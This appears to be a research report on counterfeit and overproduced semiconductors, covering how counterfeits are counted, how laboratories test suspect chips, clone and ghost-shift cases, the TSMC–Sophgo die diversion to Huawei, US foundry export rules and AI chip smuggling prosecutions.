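The survey probably undercounted every type of counterfeit, as the bureau acknowledged. Only about half of the manufacturers that had encountered counterfeits kept a database of them. Of the 14 Defense Department organisations that had found any, one had filed an incident report. One board assembler said it removed the bad part, threw it away and fitted another. Poor record-keeping affects all types, but a working overproduced chip usually goes unnoticed in the first place, so better databases would do little to help count such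 chips.

### Where the 80 per cent figure comes from

Papers on counterfeit chips often begin by stating that recycled parts, alone or together with remarked parts, make up more than 80 per cent of counterfeits. A reader could easily conclude that overproduced and cloned chips together make up less than 20 per cent.

Guin and colleagues gave the figure in two papers published in 2014. In the February paper, they wrote that more than 80 per cent of counterfeit components were recycled and remarked. In the July paper, they gave the same figure as a share of counterfeit incidents, which is a different measure because one incident can involve thousands of components. Both papers cite the Commerce Department survey elsewhere but credit this figure to a different source. They give it in a single sentence, without explaining who did the counting or what was counted.

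Later authors broadened the claim. *Silicon Dating* (2020) puts recycled parts alone at 80 to 90 per cent of all counterfeits in circulation. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) also leaves out remarked parts and puts recycled chips at more than 80 per cent of counterfeit chips in recent years. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) gives the figure as recycled chips' share of the counterfeit market.

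The July 2014 version is the only one of these that someone could plausibly have counted. A database can show what share of reported incidents involved recycled or remarked parts, but not their share of all counterfeits in circulation, because that total includes undetected ones. Guin and his co-authors acknowledged in the February paper that the size of the market was unknown. They added in July that many of the testing standards mainly address recycled and remarked parts, so laboratories that follow those standards will find many of them.

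The 80 per cent figure helps people who buy old chips from brokers know what to look for, but it is of little use for estimating how many chips a foundry might be selling without authorisation.

### ERAI's record for 2025

The most recent record comes from ERAI, which collects reports of both substandard and counterfeit parts. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* counts 748 parts reported that year, down 29.1 per cent from 2024, although global chip sales rose by 25.57 per cent. About 69 per cent were suspected counterfeits. The others did not meet their specifications, but there was too little evidence to call them counterfeit.

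Much of the fall in 2025 was unrelated to chips. Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* counted 1,055 parts, including 248 counterfeit fan assemblies that the US government had reported in a single batch. Without the fans, the count fell by only 7.4 per cent.

Changes in reporting can have much larger effects than this. The US Department of Energy's *Suspect/Counterfeit Items Reporting Data* (2025) covers all kinds of equipment, including bolts and lifting gear. Reports fell from 84 in the 2011 financial year to three in 2020, mainly because of a change in policy. Sites no longer had to report items they caught on delivery, since those items would never go into use. American seizures of counterfeit goods rose several-fold over roughly the same two decades.

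ERAI's data on testing are more relevant to overproduction. Of the suspected counterfeits reported in 2025, 24 per cent had passed electrical tests, 12 per cent had failed them, and the rest had no electrical result in their reports. Akhoundov thinks the true share that passed is probably higher, because people who report a part often leave out the tests it passed. The parts that passed must have raised suspicion for another reason, such as their markings or surface. An overproduced chip with its original markings would probably pass an inspection of those features as well.

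Independent distributors supplied about 48 per cent of the reports ERAI received in 2025, and test laboratories another 32 per cent. Original component manufacturers supplied about 4 per cent, or roughly 30 parts. These manufacturers are the companies best placed to notice an overrun, but they have reasons not to report one. A design house, for example, might prefer to settle the matter privately with a foundry it still depends on.

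One case in the 2025 report resembles a check for overproduction. Omnetics, which makes connectors, learned that distributors in China were offering more of its products than it had ever made. The surplus may have consisted of copies, or the distributors may have advertised stock they didn't have. Either way, Omnetics could tell that something was wrong without examining the connectors, because it knew how many it had made. A design house that relies on a foundry to report its yield would have a less certain number to compare against.

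### Whether AI chips are harder to counterfeit

Akhoundov suggests a possible reason why reports did not rise with sales. About 35 per cent of the industry's growth in 2025 came from high-end AI components, which are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and subject to regulatory controls.

This can explain only part of the gap. If AI components accounted for 35 per cent of a 25.57 per cent rise in sales, they contributed about 9 percentage points. The other 16.6 points came from everything else the industry sells, and reports fell slightly even without the fans. Sales are measured in dollars, so they can also rise because chips become more expensive.

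Complexity makes a chip harder to clone, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone who only has to clean or relabel a genuine chip. Xilinx, which makes complex programmable chips, was the brand most often reported to ERAI in 2025. In the Commerce Department survey, more organisations had encountered counterfeit microprocessors than any other kind of chip. Complexity is even less of an obstacle to an overproducer, which already makes the chip.

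The regulatory controls may reduce reporting as well as counterfeiting, since illegal buyers of AI chips are unlikely to tell ERAI about a suspicious one. Large lawful buyers mostly get their chips in complete servers from established makers and seldom need the brokers and test laboratories that supply most of ERAI's reports. According to a white paper by the Semiconductor Industry Association's anti-counterfeiting task force, the counterfeits reported to SIA members consistently come from purchases on the open market. A packager that sold extra AI chips directly to a willing customer would bypass that market.

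ERAI would therefore probably receive few reports about AI chips even if someone were overproducing them. Akhoundov may well be right that AI chips are seldom counterfeited, but a low number of reports doesn't prove it.

Neither of the two ERAI reports mentions a counterfeit data-centre AI chip, though they mostly discuss brands and broad types of part, not individual models. The server maker Supermicro is among the brands reported for the first time in 2025, but Akhoundov does not say what the part was. News coverage of the illicit trade in AI chips tends to be about smuggling, as in Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. This evidence is too limited to conclude that nobody has ever sold a counterfeit one.

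Repaired hardware comes closest. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), which draws on visits to people who trade in and use restricted Nvidia processors, describes independent repair shops that salvage valuable silicon from dead circuit boards and modify it by hand. A repaired processor becomes a recycled counterfeit if the seller passes it off as new, but a satisfied customer would have no reason to report it.

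## What opening and testing suspect chips shows

Many reports of counterfeits begin with someone examining a suspect chip under a microscope. Laboratories have become skilled at this work, but they mostly look for signs that a chip is old, relabelled, faulty or of the wrong design, and an overproduced chip may be none of these.

### What each test can find

Laboratories usually start with cheap tests that leave the chip intact, then move to slower ones that may destroy it. The table, based largely on the defects that Guin and colleagues describe, lists the main tests and the types of suspect chip each exposes best.

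| Test | What gives a counterfeit away | Types it exposes best |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Scratches, damaged pins, an old label under the new one | Recycled and remarked |
| X-ray | A die of the wrong size, missing or broken wires | Cloned, and remarked if the die is a different one |
| Opening the package | Another company's logo on the die, or an unfamiliar layout | Cloned, remarked and some tampered |
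| Electrical tests | Wrong voltages, failure in heat or cold, slowing with age | Out-of-specification, recycled, and remarked as a higher grade |

No test detects forged papers directly, but any of these tests can contradict what the papers claim.

In a visual inspection, a technician examines the package and pins at less than ten times magnification and notes the part number, date code and lot code. Guin and his co-authors show an Intel chip with the imprint of a heat sink on it, which means it had already been used. On another chip, traces of the original label are visible under the new one. Solvents and scraping can reveal a coating that hides an old label. But counterfeiters have improved. *Counterfeit Microcircuits* (Olney, 2011) shows examples with excellent ink and laser markings. Olney, then a director of reliability at the chipmaker Analog Devices, warned that sometimes only the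 original maker can tell a good chip from a bad one.

X-rays show the die and its wires through the package. The technician compares the image with one of a known good chip or, if none is available, with images of other chips from the same lot. Guin et al. give examples of a package with no wires inside and a lot with two sizes of die. X-ray fluorescence identifies the metals on the pins, which may show that a supposedly new chip came off an old circuit board.

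Comparing chips within a lot does not help if the whole lot is fake. ERAI describes 50 amplifier chips, sold as Analog Devices' AD822, that passed visual inspection and tests for relabelling. The laboratory X-rayed five of them, and they matched one another. When it opened the package, it found a die with an unknown logo and a layout unlike a genuine AD822's. It then tested 49 of the chips electrically, and all of them failed because their output voltage was too low.

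Electrical tests range from simple measurements of voltage and current to programs that exercise the whole chip. Testers often repeat them in heat and cold, since a chip that works at room temperature can still fall short of its specification at other temperatures. Guin and colleagues cite a chip that failed at −35 °C although it was rated for lower temperatures. Such a failure doesn't prove that a chip is counterfeit, because genuine chips fail too. If a failed electrical test is the only evidence against a part, ERAI can class it as nonconforming but not as counterfeit, according to Akhoundov.

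### Why a good overproduced chip passes

An overproduced die is made from the design house's own masks, so its layout is correct. If the usual packager assembles it, the package and wires will also be correct, and if the chip passes the full set of tests, it will meet its specification. A laboratory that compares such a chip with a known good one will find nothing wrong.

Electrical tests that detect used chips don't catch overproduced ones, because overproduced chips are new. The better a test recognises new chips, the more reliably it will pass them. Guin and colleagues describe a method in which software learns the electrical pattern of new chips and flags any chip that falls outside it. In one experiment, researchers took 49 measurements on each of 313 microprocessors, first when the chips were new and then at four points during burn-in, a test that ages chips quickly by running them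 under stress. They condensed the measurements into nine combined figures and trained the software on half of the new chips. It then sorted new from aged chips without error, although burn-in only imitates ordinary use, and the method needs trustworthy data on new chips.

Using more tests doesn't solve this. Guin and his co-authors had earlier catalogued the types of counterfeit, their defects and the available tests, assessed how well the tests detect the defects, and proposed a way to choose the combination with the widest coverage. Combining tests usually helps. As a hypothetical example, if visual inspection catches 60 per cent of relabelled chips, an ultrasound scan catches 50 per cent, and the two tests miss chips independently, together they miss 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, and catch 80 per cent. But good overproduced chips have no defects for either test to find, so the tests catch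 none of them, whether used separately or together.

Newer tests will probably help more with clones and tampering than with overproduced chips. In *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year*, Das (2026) reported in April that a full update of the AS6171 test standard was still in progress. The planned additions include methods for checking a chip's netlist and for examining whole circuit boards. A netlist check would not flag an overproduced chip, because its netlist would be correct.

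Overproducers may take shortcuts that leave traces. A foundry employee who steals dies may need another packager, whose plastic, wires or printing could look slightly different. Someone who skips the final tests will sell some chips that don't work. A laboratory can find these flaws, but it can't conclude from them that the chip was overproduced.

### Andrew Huang's memory cards

An investigation of memory cards in 2010 shows how much a determined engineer can learn from physical evidence. In December 2009 Andrew "Bunnie" Huang, an American engineer, was in China overseeing production of the Chumby One, a small digital device made by his company, Chumby. The factory told him that many more units than usual were failing, and he traced the failures to about a thousand microSD cards from a single lot. The cards, which cost $4 to $5 each, carried the brand of the American memory company Kingston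 and came from an authorised Kingston distributor. Kingston refused to take them back because Chumby had already written data to them.

Huang writes in *On MicroSD Problems*, on his Bunnie Studios blog, that he first noticed the printing. Every suspect card had the same lot code, printed with the same stencil as the logo. On a normal Kingston card, the lot code was laser-marked and changed with every tray of 96 cards.

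Huang then read the identification data stored in the cards. One suspect card had the serial number 2,400, and the others he mentions had numbers in the hundreds or thousands. A normal card from the same distributor had the number 2,623,720,166. Nobody had filled in the date on the suspect card, so it read as the year 2000, before 2-gigabyte microSD cards existed. He also didn't recognise the manufacturer's code.

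Huang suspected from the low serial numbers that the cards came from a "ghost shift", in which a worker enters the factory late at night and runs the machines off the books. He said ghost shifts often use substandard material rescued on its way to the grinder. The products can look authentic because they come off the same line as the genuine ones. Cards made this way would be both overproduced and out-of-specification.

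Huang took his evidence to Kingston's distributor in China and its sales representative in the United States. They eventually insisted that the cards were authentic. They exchanged the whole batch for new cards but never explained the strange identification data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bad memory card?* (2010), a Kingston spokesman said the company planned to issue a statement. The newspaper promised to add the statement to the article, but the article still doesn't contain one.

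Huang collected more cards so he could compare what was inside them. He bought about ten in Shenzhen's electronics markets, where he watched sellers put loose cards into Kingston packaging and add a certificate with a hologram. One family was packing dozens of cards that didn't have Kingston's name on them. Huang used nitric acid to dissolve the plastic around seven cards, including the suspect one, two normal Kingston cards and one of the family's.

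A microSD card contains flash memory and a small controller chip that manages it. In the normal Kingston cards, both came from Toshiba. The suspect card also had memory from the factory that Toshiba shared with SanDisk, but its controller was the same as the one in the family's card, which Huang considered an outright fake and which also had a low serial number, 595. The suspect card was the only one with its chips side by side instead of stacked.

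Even then, Huang hesitated to call the suspect card a fake, and he never claimed to have proved that a ghost shift made it. But Engadget's *The surprisingly seedy side of microSD production* (2010) presented the ghost shift as his conclusion.

A more ordinary explanation fits much of the evidence. Kingston bought its memory chips from other companies and may have used a small supplier that started its serial numbers near zero and left the date blank. The unfamiliar manufacturer code is also weak evidence of fraud. Camera Memory Speed, a website about memory cards, explains that the industry body that assigns these codes keeps the list confidential, and that a code may belong to a brand's supplier or to the controller's maker.

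Two readers of Huang's blog found the same manufacturer's code on Kingston cards from ordinary North American sellers. One had a 4-gigabyte card with a blank date and the serial number 3,169, while the other had cards with sensible serial numbers and dates from October 2009. One rogue worker's night shift is unlikely to explain all of these cards. But a third reader sent Kingston photographs of a similar-looking card from an Amazon seller, and Kingston replied that it was counterfeit.

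To prove a ghost shift, Huang would have had to find the plant that assembled the cards and compare its production records with what it had shipped, but Huang had only the cards. Even a count of the plant's memory purchases might have missed the fraud. If the worker used rejected memory chips, the purchases of good chips would still match the reported output, so someone would also have had to count the scrapped chips.

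### Whether true clones exist

Opening the package is more useful against clones, because a copied chip often has a different die. In *Do Cloned Parts Exist in the Market?*, Snider and Heinichen describe an ERAI alert about chips sold under the brand of Altera, a maker of programmable chips. A laboratory had concluded that the chips were "clone material".

The suspect chips' labels had inconsistent fonts and grammar and seemed to have been altered, and the metal on the pins didn't match the code on the factory label. But solvents and scraping revealed no sign of resurfacing. X-rays showed that the die was a different size and had different wiring from the one in a known good Altera chip. When the laboratory opened the suspect chips, their dies matched one another but differed "significantly" from the genuine one.

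This shows that the suspect chips differed from the reference chip, but it doesn't show that anyone had cloned them. They could have been another company's chips with Altera's name on them. Less plausibly, given the state of the labels, they could have been genuine chips from a different version of the design, since makers sometimes revise a die and keep the part number. Altera could have settled the question, but Snider and Heinichen do not report that it did.

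The ERAI members whom Snider and Heinichen consulted disagreed about whether true clones exist. Some thought reverse-engineering a chip would take too much time and money to be worthwhile. Others said the existence of clones was uncertain because manufacturers disclose too little about their products, particularly when one company takes over another's products. Most of those in distribution thought nobody could authenticate a part without more help from its manufacturer. Snider and Heinichen left open whether clones exist, and suggested that the answer might not matter much to a buyer who only wants to keep counterfeits out. It would matter to the keeper of a chip registry, because a clone means there is another source of chips to find.

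The doubts about cost apply mainly to copying a finished chip layer by layer, which a cloner may not need to do. The Scottish company FTDI sells the FT232RL, a popular chip that lets computers communicate with older equipment through a USB port. Zeptobars (2014), a site that photographs the insides of chips, opened a genuine FT232RL and a fake one and found completely different dies. The fake had far more contact pads than the job required and was marked "SR1107 2011-12 SUPEREAL". It was apparently a general-purpose microcontroller, a tiny computer on a chip, with built-in software that made it behave like FTDI's product, so its makers did not need to copy the layout.

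FTDI discovered the problem when a Chinese-made cable behaved strangely. It could not reproduce the behaviour, so it obtained samples and found a clone inside, according to Hackaday's *Adafruit Interviews The CEO Of FTDI* (2016). The Register (2016) reports that FTDI's chief executive, Fred Dart, described the cloning as a professional operation. FTDI responded through its driver, the software a computer uses to communicate with the chip. One version disabled products that contained the fakes, but FTDI withdrew it after users complained. This kind of defence relies on the clone behaving differently from the original, so it wouldn't work against an overproduced chip.

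Stealing the design files is another way to avoid reverse engineering a chip. An Analog Devices engineer named Yu started his own chip business, Tricon MMIC, while he still worked there. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that investigators found exact copies of hundreds of Analog Devices files on his home computer. Evidence at his trial showed that every chip his business sold relied on stolen Analog Devices designs. Yu sold the chips through his own company, so his customers may not have thought they were buying Analog Devices products. The definition of cloning in AS6171 still seems to cover the chips, since it includes designs leaked by someone with access.

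These two cases are good evidence that people clone and sell chips, but much weaker evidence about AI chips. The genuine FT232RL die measures about 3.3 by 3.2 millimetres, about an eightieth the area of the largest AI dies, and a cheap microcontroller can do its job. No cheap chip could do the job of an AI processor. Yu's method is more worrying because stolen files can describe a chip of any size, but a thief would still need a foundry able to make it.

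### The missing proof of an overrun

No case of overproduction is as well documented. A web search found no court judgment against a chip foundry or packager for making and selling more chips than its customer ordered.

The foundry conviction closest to overproduction concerned stolen designs. UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, pleaded guilty to trade secret theft after engineers it had hired from the memory maker Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary brought confidential information with them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a UMC executive approved two laptops that were kept off the company's network so that staff could use the information on them. UMC was developing memory technology for a Chinese company, Fujian Jinhua, and nobody accused it of overproducing an existing customer's chips.

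Other chip prosecutions have even less to do with overproduction. Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer, was convicted in 2019 of conspiring to break export controls and other crimes, but the U.S. Department of Justice describes the chipmaker as the victim of his fraud. Rogelio Vasquez pleaded guilty to selling old chips that someone in China had repainted and relabelled as Xilinx, Intel and Analog Devices products, as In Compliance Magazine's *Businessman Receives Prison Sentence for Selling Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* reports. Courts have dealt with recycled and remarked chips, stolen designs and deceived chipmakers, but apparently not with a foundry that overproduced chips.

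This shows little, because a search of this kind could easily miss a judgment published only in Chinese and would not find a dispute settled in private arbitration. A design house would also struggle to build a case from the extra chips alone, since they would look like the ones it had ordered. It would need the foundry's internal records or a foundry employee willing to talk.

There are some hints that surplus material leaves packaging plants. Das shows X-rays of a genuine Analog Devices AD826 amplifier and a fake one. In his caption, he identifies the fake as a product of another chipmaker, Elantec, that appears to be made from assembly rejects. If so, someone took chips that a packaging line had thrown out and sold them under a better-known name. Another of his slides shows a chip that carries an Intel copyright notice and that Rochester Electronics, which specialises in discontinued chips,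 identified as "illegally manufactured". It is unclear from the slide whether the maker had copied the design or had used the genuine one to make extra chips.

The most detailed description of an overrun is a comment on Huang's blog. A reader signing as TomA wrote that whole batches of his company's circuit boards began failing when tested at different temperatures. The company traced the failures to a radio chip that only one manufacturer made. The chip cost about $2 and was nearly obsolete, so it hardly seemed worth copying. Failure analysts found sloppy labels, a different package and corroded metal on the die, but the die carried the real manufacturer's logo.

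The analysts suspected that someone on the manufacturer's packaging line had been stealing dies. He might have taken dies that narrowly failed their tests, or good ones that he had reported as failures. A friend with another packaging line could then have assembled them. This closely resembles the overproduction that Guin and colleagues describe, but it is a guess in an anonymous comment, and TomA acknowledged that the analysts could not prove it.

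Like Huang and FTDI, TomA's company noticed a problem only because something malfunctioned, which a good overproduced chip would not do. The FTDI case proves that cloning happens, and one solid case would prove that overproduction does too. But even a hundred cases would not show how common either practice is, because nobody chose the chips at random. Estimating that would require testing a random sample from a known stock of chips and, for overproduction, a reliable record of how many chips the maker was supposed to produce.

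The connector maker Omnetics knew how many connectors it had made, and it found Chinese distributors offering more than that. But the same connectors could have been offered more than once. If five distributors each advertised the same 1,000 connectors, there would seem to be 5,000. To find out whether the connectors were copies, Omnetics would have had to buy some and examine them. If they were identical to its own, it would have had to look for a leak in its own production or a contractor's.

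Inspectors of AI chips could combine the two methods in a similar way. If they found more chips of a model than the registry listed, they could open some of the suspect ones to find out where the surplus came from. A different die layout would suggest another design, perhaps a clone. If the layout matched, the inspectors would turn to the original foundry's records.

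## What prosecutions and investigations of AI chip diversion show

Since 2024, American officials have investigated or prosecuted several cases in which advanced chips reached China against US rules. Most involve smuggling finished Nvidia hardware. In the largest case, though, a foundry made dies to order for a customer that was apparently acting for someone else, and without that deception the foundry would probably not have made them.

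### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

US export rules bar Huawei from having its Ascend processors made at TSMC. The US Commerce Department keeps the company on the Entity List, a list of organisations that need a licence to receive certain goods, and the restriction applies to TSMC's factories in Taiwan because they use American equipment. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, examined the Ascend 910B processor in a Huawei accelerator card and found that one of the dies inside had come from TSMC. The card was an Atlas 300T A2, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

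The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese design house, according to two unnamed people familiar with the Commerce Department's investigation. Reuters quoted them in an April 2025 report carried by Claims Journal (2025). In an August 2026 letter to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote that Sophgo had ordered roughly $500 million of wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei, which used the dies in the 910B and the later 910C. He called Sophgo a front company. In October 2024, Sophgo had denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

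Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million dies to this design and that they likely ended up with Huawei. TSMC's order records would show the exact number, but they are not public. If his estimate and the figure for Sophgo's total payment are roughly right, Sophgo paid about $170 a die. Each 910C needs two dies, so three million would be enough for about 1.5 million processors, before packaging losses. That is more than three times the estimated 450,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, although Huawei's processors are generally less powerful than the best Nvidia ones.

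TSMC told Reuters that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, was committed to obeying the law and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. The claim about Huawei can be true in a narrow sense, since the order was in Sophgo's name. Bloomberg reported at the time that TSMC had stopped shipments to a client in mid-October 2024, after learning that the client's chips were reaching Huawei, and had told the American and Taiwanese governments. Heim said that the design was for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China, given the risk of diversion.

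The Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nanometres or more advanced nodes to China, and it put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Its case against TSMC has moved more slowly. The department usually begins by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which gives it 30 days to respond. It had taken no public action against TSMC by April 2025, and in August 2026 Moolenaar still described the penalty as "potential". Export regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the offending transactions, so the fine for $500 million of wafers could reach about $1 billion, which fits the "$1 billion or more" that Reuters' sources mentioned.

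### Whether the foundry overproduced

TSMC did not overproduce these dies, because a customer ordered and paid for them. The alleged lie was about who the dies were for, so this case is an example of a front company, one of the four kinds of untracked production.

If TSMC's account is right, a supposed design house deceived the foundry, which is the reverse of an overrun. Forged documentation is the closest of the seven types of counterfeit, but the final buyer, Huawei, knew what it was getting.

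The Sophgo order still affected the number of chips much as an overrun would. Unlike smuggling, it created new AI dies for Huawei, a company that US rules were meant to keep from getting them. The total may have grown by less than three million dies, because TSMC might otherwise have used the same production lines for another customer's AI chips, but Huawei's share certainly grew.

Whether a chip registry would have revealed the diversion depends on when registration begins. Moolenaar's letter indicates that TSMC exported the dies unpackaged. If TSMC had been required to register dies as soon as it cut them from the wafer, the registry would have listed nearly three million under Sophgo's name, and someone could have asked Sophgo to show where they were. If registration began with the finished chip, the first company required to report would have been the one that packaged the dies for Huawei,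 which would have had little reason to comply. The dies also needed high-bandwidth memory. In a December 2025 letter quoted by the House Select Committee on China (2025), Moolenaar had written that Huawei's flagship chip appeared to come from "Taiwan and South Korea". The South Korean part was presumably the memory, so a record of memory sales might have offered a second chance to detect the diversion.

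TechInsights could detect the diversion by opening a single card because TSMC should not have made any die in a recent Huawei processor. The teardown could not show how many dies had been diverted. Finding a TSMC die in an Nvidia chip would not show that the chip was overproduced, because Nvidia's authorized chips also contain TSMC dies.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The United States responded to the Sophgo case with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule. It took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply with its new requirements from the end of that month.

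Until then, foundries had largely relied on what customers told them about a chip's performance. In October 2023, the bureau advised them to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold and pay another company to package it into something more powerful. The foundry might not be able to check, because some contracts forbid it to analyse the customer's design files, and performance is hard to judge from those files anyway.

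The rule therefore starts from a presumption. When a foundry or packager exports a logic die made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, it must assume that the die is a restricted data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. The designer is on the bureau's approved list, or belongs to a second, temporary category of "authorised" designers.
2. The foundry packages the die itself, outside China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished chip has few enough transistors.
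3. A packager on the bureau's approved list gives the same attestation.

To meet the transistor limit, the whole package must contain fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The limit stays at 30 billion for packages with high-bandwidth memory.

The foundry calculates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. If a process fits 90 million per square millimetre, a 500 mm² die counts as 45 billion transistors, which was below the old warning level but is well above the new limit. Splitting it into two 250 mm² dies would not bring the package under the limit, because the total would still be 45 billion.

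At that assumed density, one of the 910C's dies, at about 665 mm², would count as having roughly 60 billion transistors. That exceeds even the old figure, but the old warning also required high-bandwidth memory, which a bare die lacks, so a foundry could have argued that the warning did not apply. Under the 2025 rule, a Chinese company such as Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorised designer, and no honest attestation would have brought the die under the limit, so TSMC would have needed a licence.

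The first approved list contained 33 design houses, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Boeing. There were 24 approved packagers, including Amkor, ASE and TSMC itself. A committee of US agencies chose them partly for their history of complying with export controls. To be authorised, a designer had to be headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, have no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and agree to supply information about itself. Since 13 April 2026, it has also had to apply for approved status, and its authorised status lapses 180 days after it applies.

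The reporting duties superficially resemble an early chip registry. Every quarter, a foundry must tell the bureau about the restricted chips it makes for authorised designers, giving each customer's name and address, the products and the quantity sold. It must also complete a vetting form for each customer, covering warning signs such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer that seems to be overpaying.

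These reports would leave two large gaps in a count of AI chips. Foundries need not file them for approved designers, who include the two market leaders, Nvidia and AMD. The reports also cover chips sold, so they would omit any die that a foundry made and hid. The rule was written to catch customers who should not be getting chips, whereas a foundry overproducing Nvidia dies would have a customer the bureau already trusts.

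*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, published by the think tank CSIS, considers the foundry rule from the companies' side. Its two authors, one of them a former TSMC lawyer, thought the rule greatly reduced the risk of designers misdescribing their chips. They noted that it also affects many chips unrelated to AI, because a modest 14-nanometre chip can lose its export route if no trusted company will vouch for its performance. They doubted that the bureau had the capacity to enforce the rule.

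### The rule after May 2025

The foundry rule tells companies which chips to treat as restricted, but the worldwide licence requirement for exporting them came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate regulation issued the same month. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which left it unclear whether a foundry still needed a licence to send advanced dies to an unvetted designer in, say, Singapore.

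Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that the decision had removed the requirement that made the foundry rule effective. She wrote that foundries could once again make chips for unvetted intermediaries, as in the Sophgo case. Moolenaar thought the problem was ambiguity. He believed TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule, but worried that some company might adopt the looser reading, and asked the bureau to confirm that the rule was in force.

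On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption about advanced dies and made it harder to overcome. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the tighter terms apply to work for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

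The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) describes the immediate effect of the new rule. Before the rule, TSMC could test whether certain Chinese designs fell below the US limits and make those that did. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until then, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements. TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. It will generally offer these customers only 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

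TSMC's new guidance also calls for closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in places such as Europe and Japan. These are the right kind of checks for front companies. Sophgo was an easy case because it was openly Chinese, but a company registered in a friendly country, with its real owner hidden behind several other companies, would be much harder to spot.

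### Wafers sent to a restricted packager

The case against GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, involved packaging, the next stage of production. Between February 2021 and October 2022, the company sent 74 shipments of wafers, worth $17 million in total, to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packager. The Commerce Department had put SJ Semiconductor on the Entity List in December 2020 because of its links to SMIC. In late 2024 the department fined GlobalFoundries $500,000, according to PC Gamer's *Ex-AMD fab GlobalFoundries has been fined $500K*. The fine was small because the company had reported the shipments itself and cooperated with the investigation.

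The penalty came to about 3 per cent of the value of the goods, whereas TSMC could in principle pay 200 per cent. The disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over $1.1 billion of drives sold to Huawei, or about 27 per cent. A large discount for confessing gives a foundry some reason to search its records for mistakes. A foundry that was overproducing on purpose would have less reason to confess, and would also have to face the customer it had cheated.

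GlobalFoundries knew what it had shipped and to whom, and its offence was shipping to that recipient without a licence. PC Gamer's account does not suggest that the wafers carried AI chips or that any were missing from the company's books. The case still matters for counting chips because dies often travel between companies as whole wafers, before they are finished products, and a registry that did not cover wafers in transit would have no record of such a shipment. Within about two months of the fine becoming public, the bureau put GlobalFoundries on its first list of approved packagers.

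### The smuggling prosecutions

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 that the current administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarises the records of five prosecutions with 14 defendants. The table sorts the main methods by the type of counterfeit they most resemble. All of these methods are prosecutors' allegations.

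| Case | Alleged method | Nearest type | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | A US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and applied the label of a brand that did not exist, SANDKYAN | Remarked | Reading the chip's electronic number |
| Tampa | A property company with no completed property deals posed as the buyer | Forged documentation | Checking the buyer's business |
| Los Angeles | Shipments carried labels for Malaysia or Singapore but were bound for China | Forged documentation | Checking that the goods arrived and stayed |
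| Supermicro | Inspectors saw dummy servers in place of real ones | A non-working fake | Switching the servers on |
| Supermicro | A broker and others swapped serial-number stickers before an inspection | Remarked | Reading the numbers stored in the hardware |

In the Houston case, the label made expensive processors look like an unknown company's goods. In the Los Angeles case, the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left the United States, and prosecutors said exports to the two stated destinations did not require a licence at the time. The November 2026 rule requires one for both countries, unless the buyer is an American company.

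In the most elaborate case, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and Steven Chang, the former general manager of its Taiwanese branch, in March 2026. On 8 December, the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced that they had added a third defendant, Sam Shao. Prosecutors allege that the three diverted servers to China for customers that included Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Shao is accused of financing the purchases and coordinating the onward shipments. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say Chang is still at large. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

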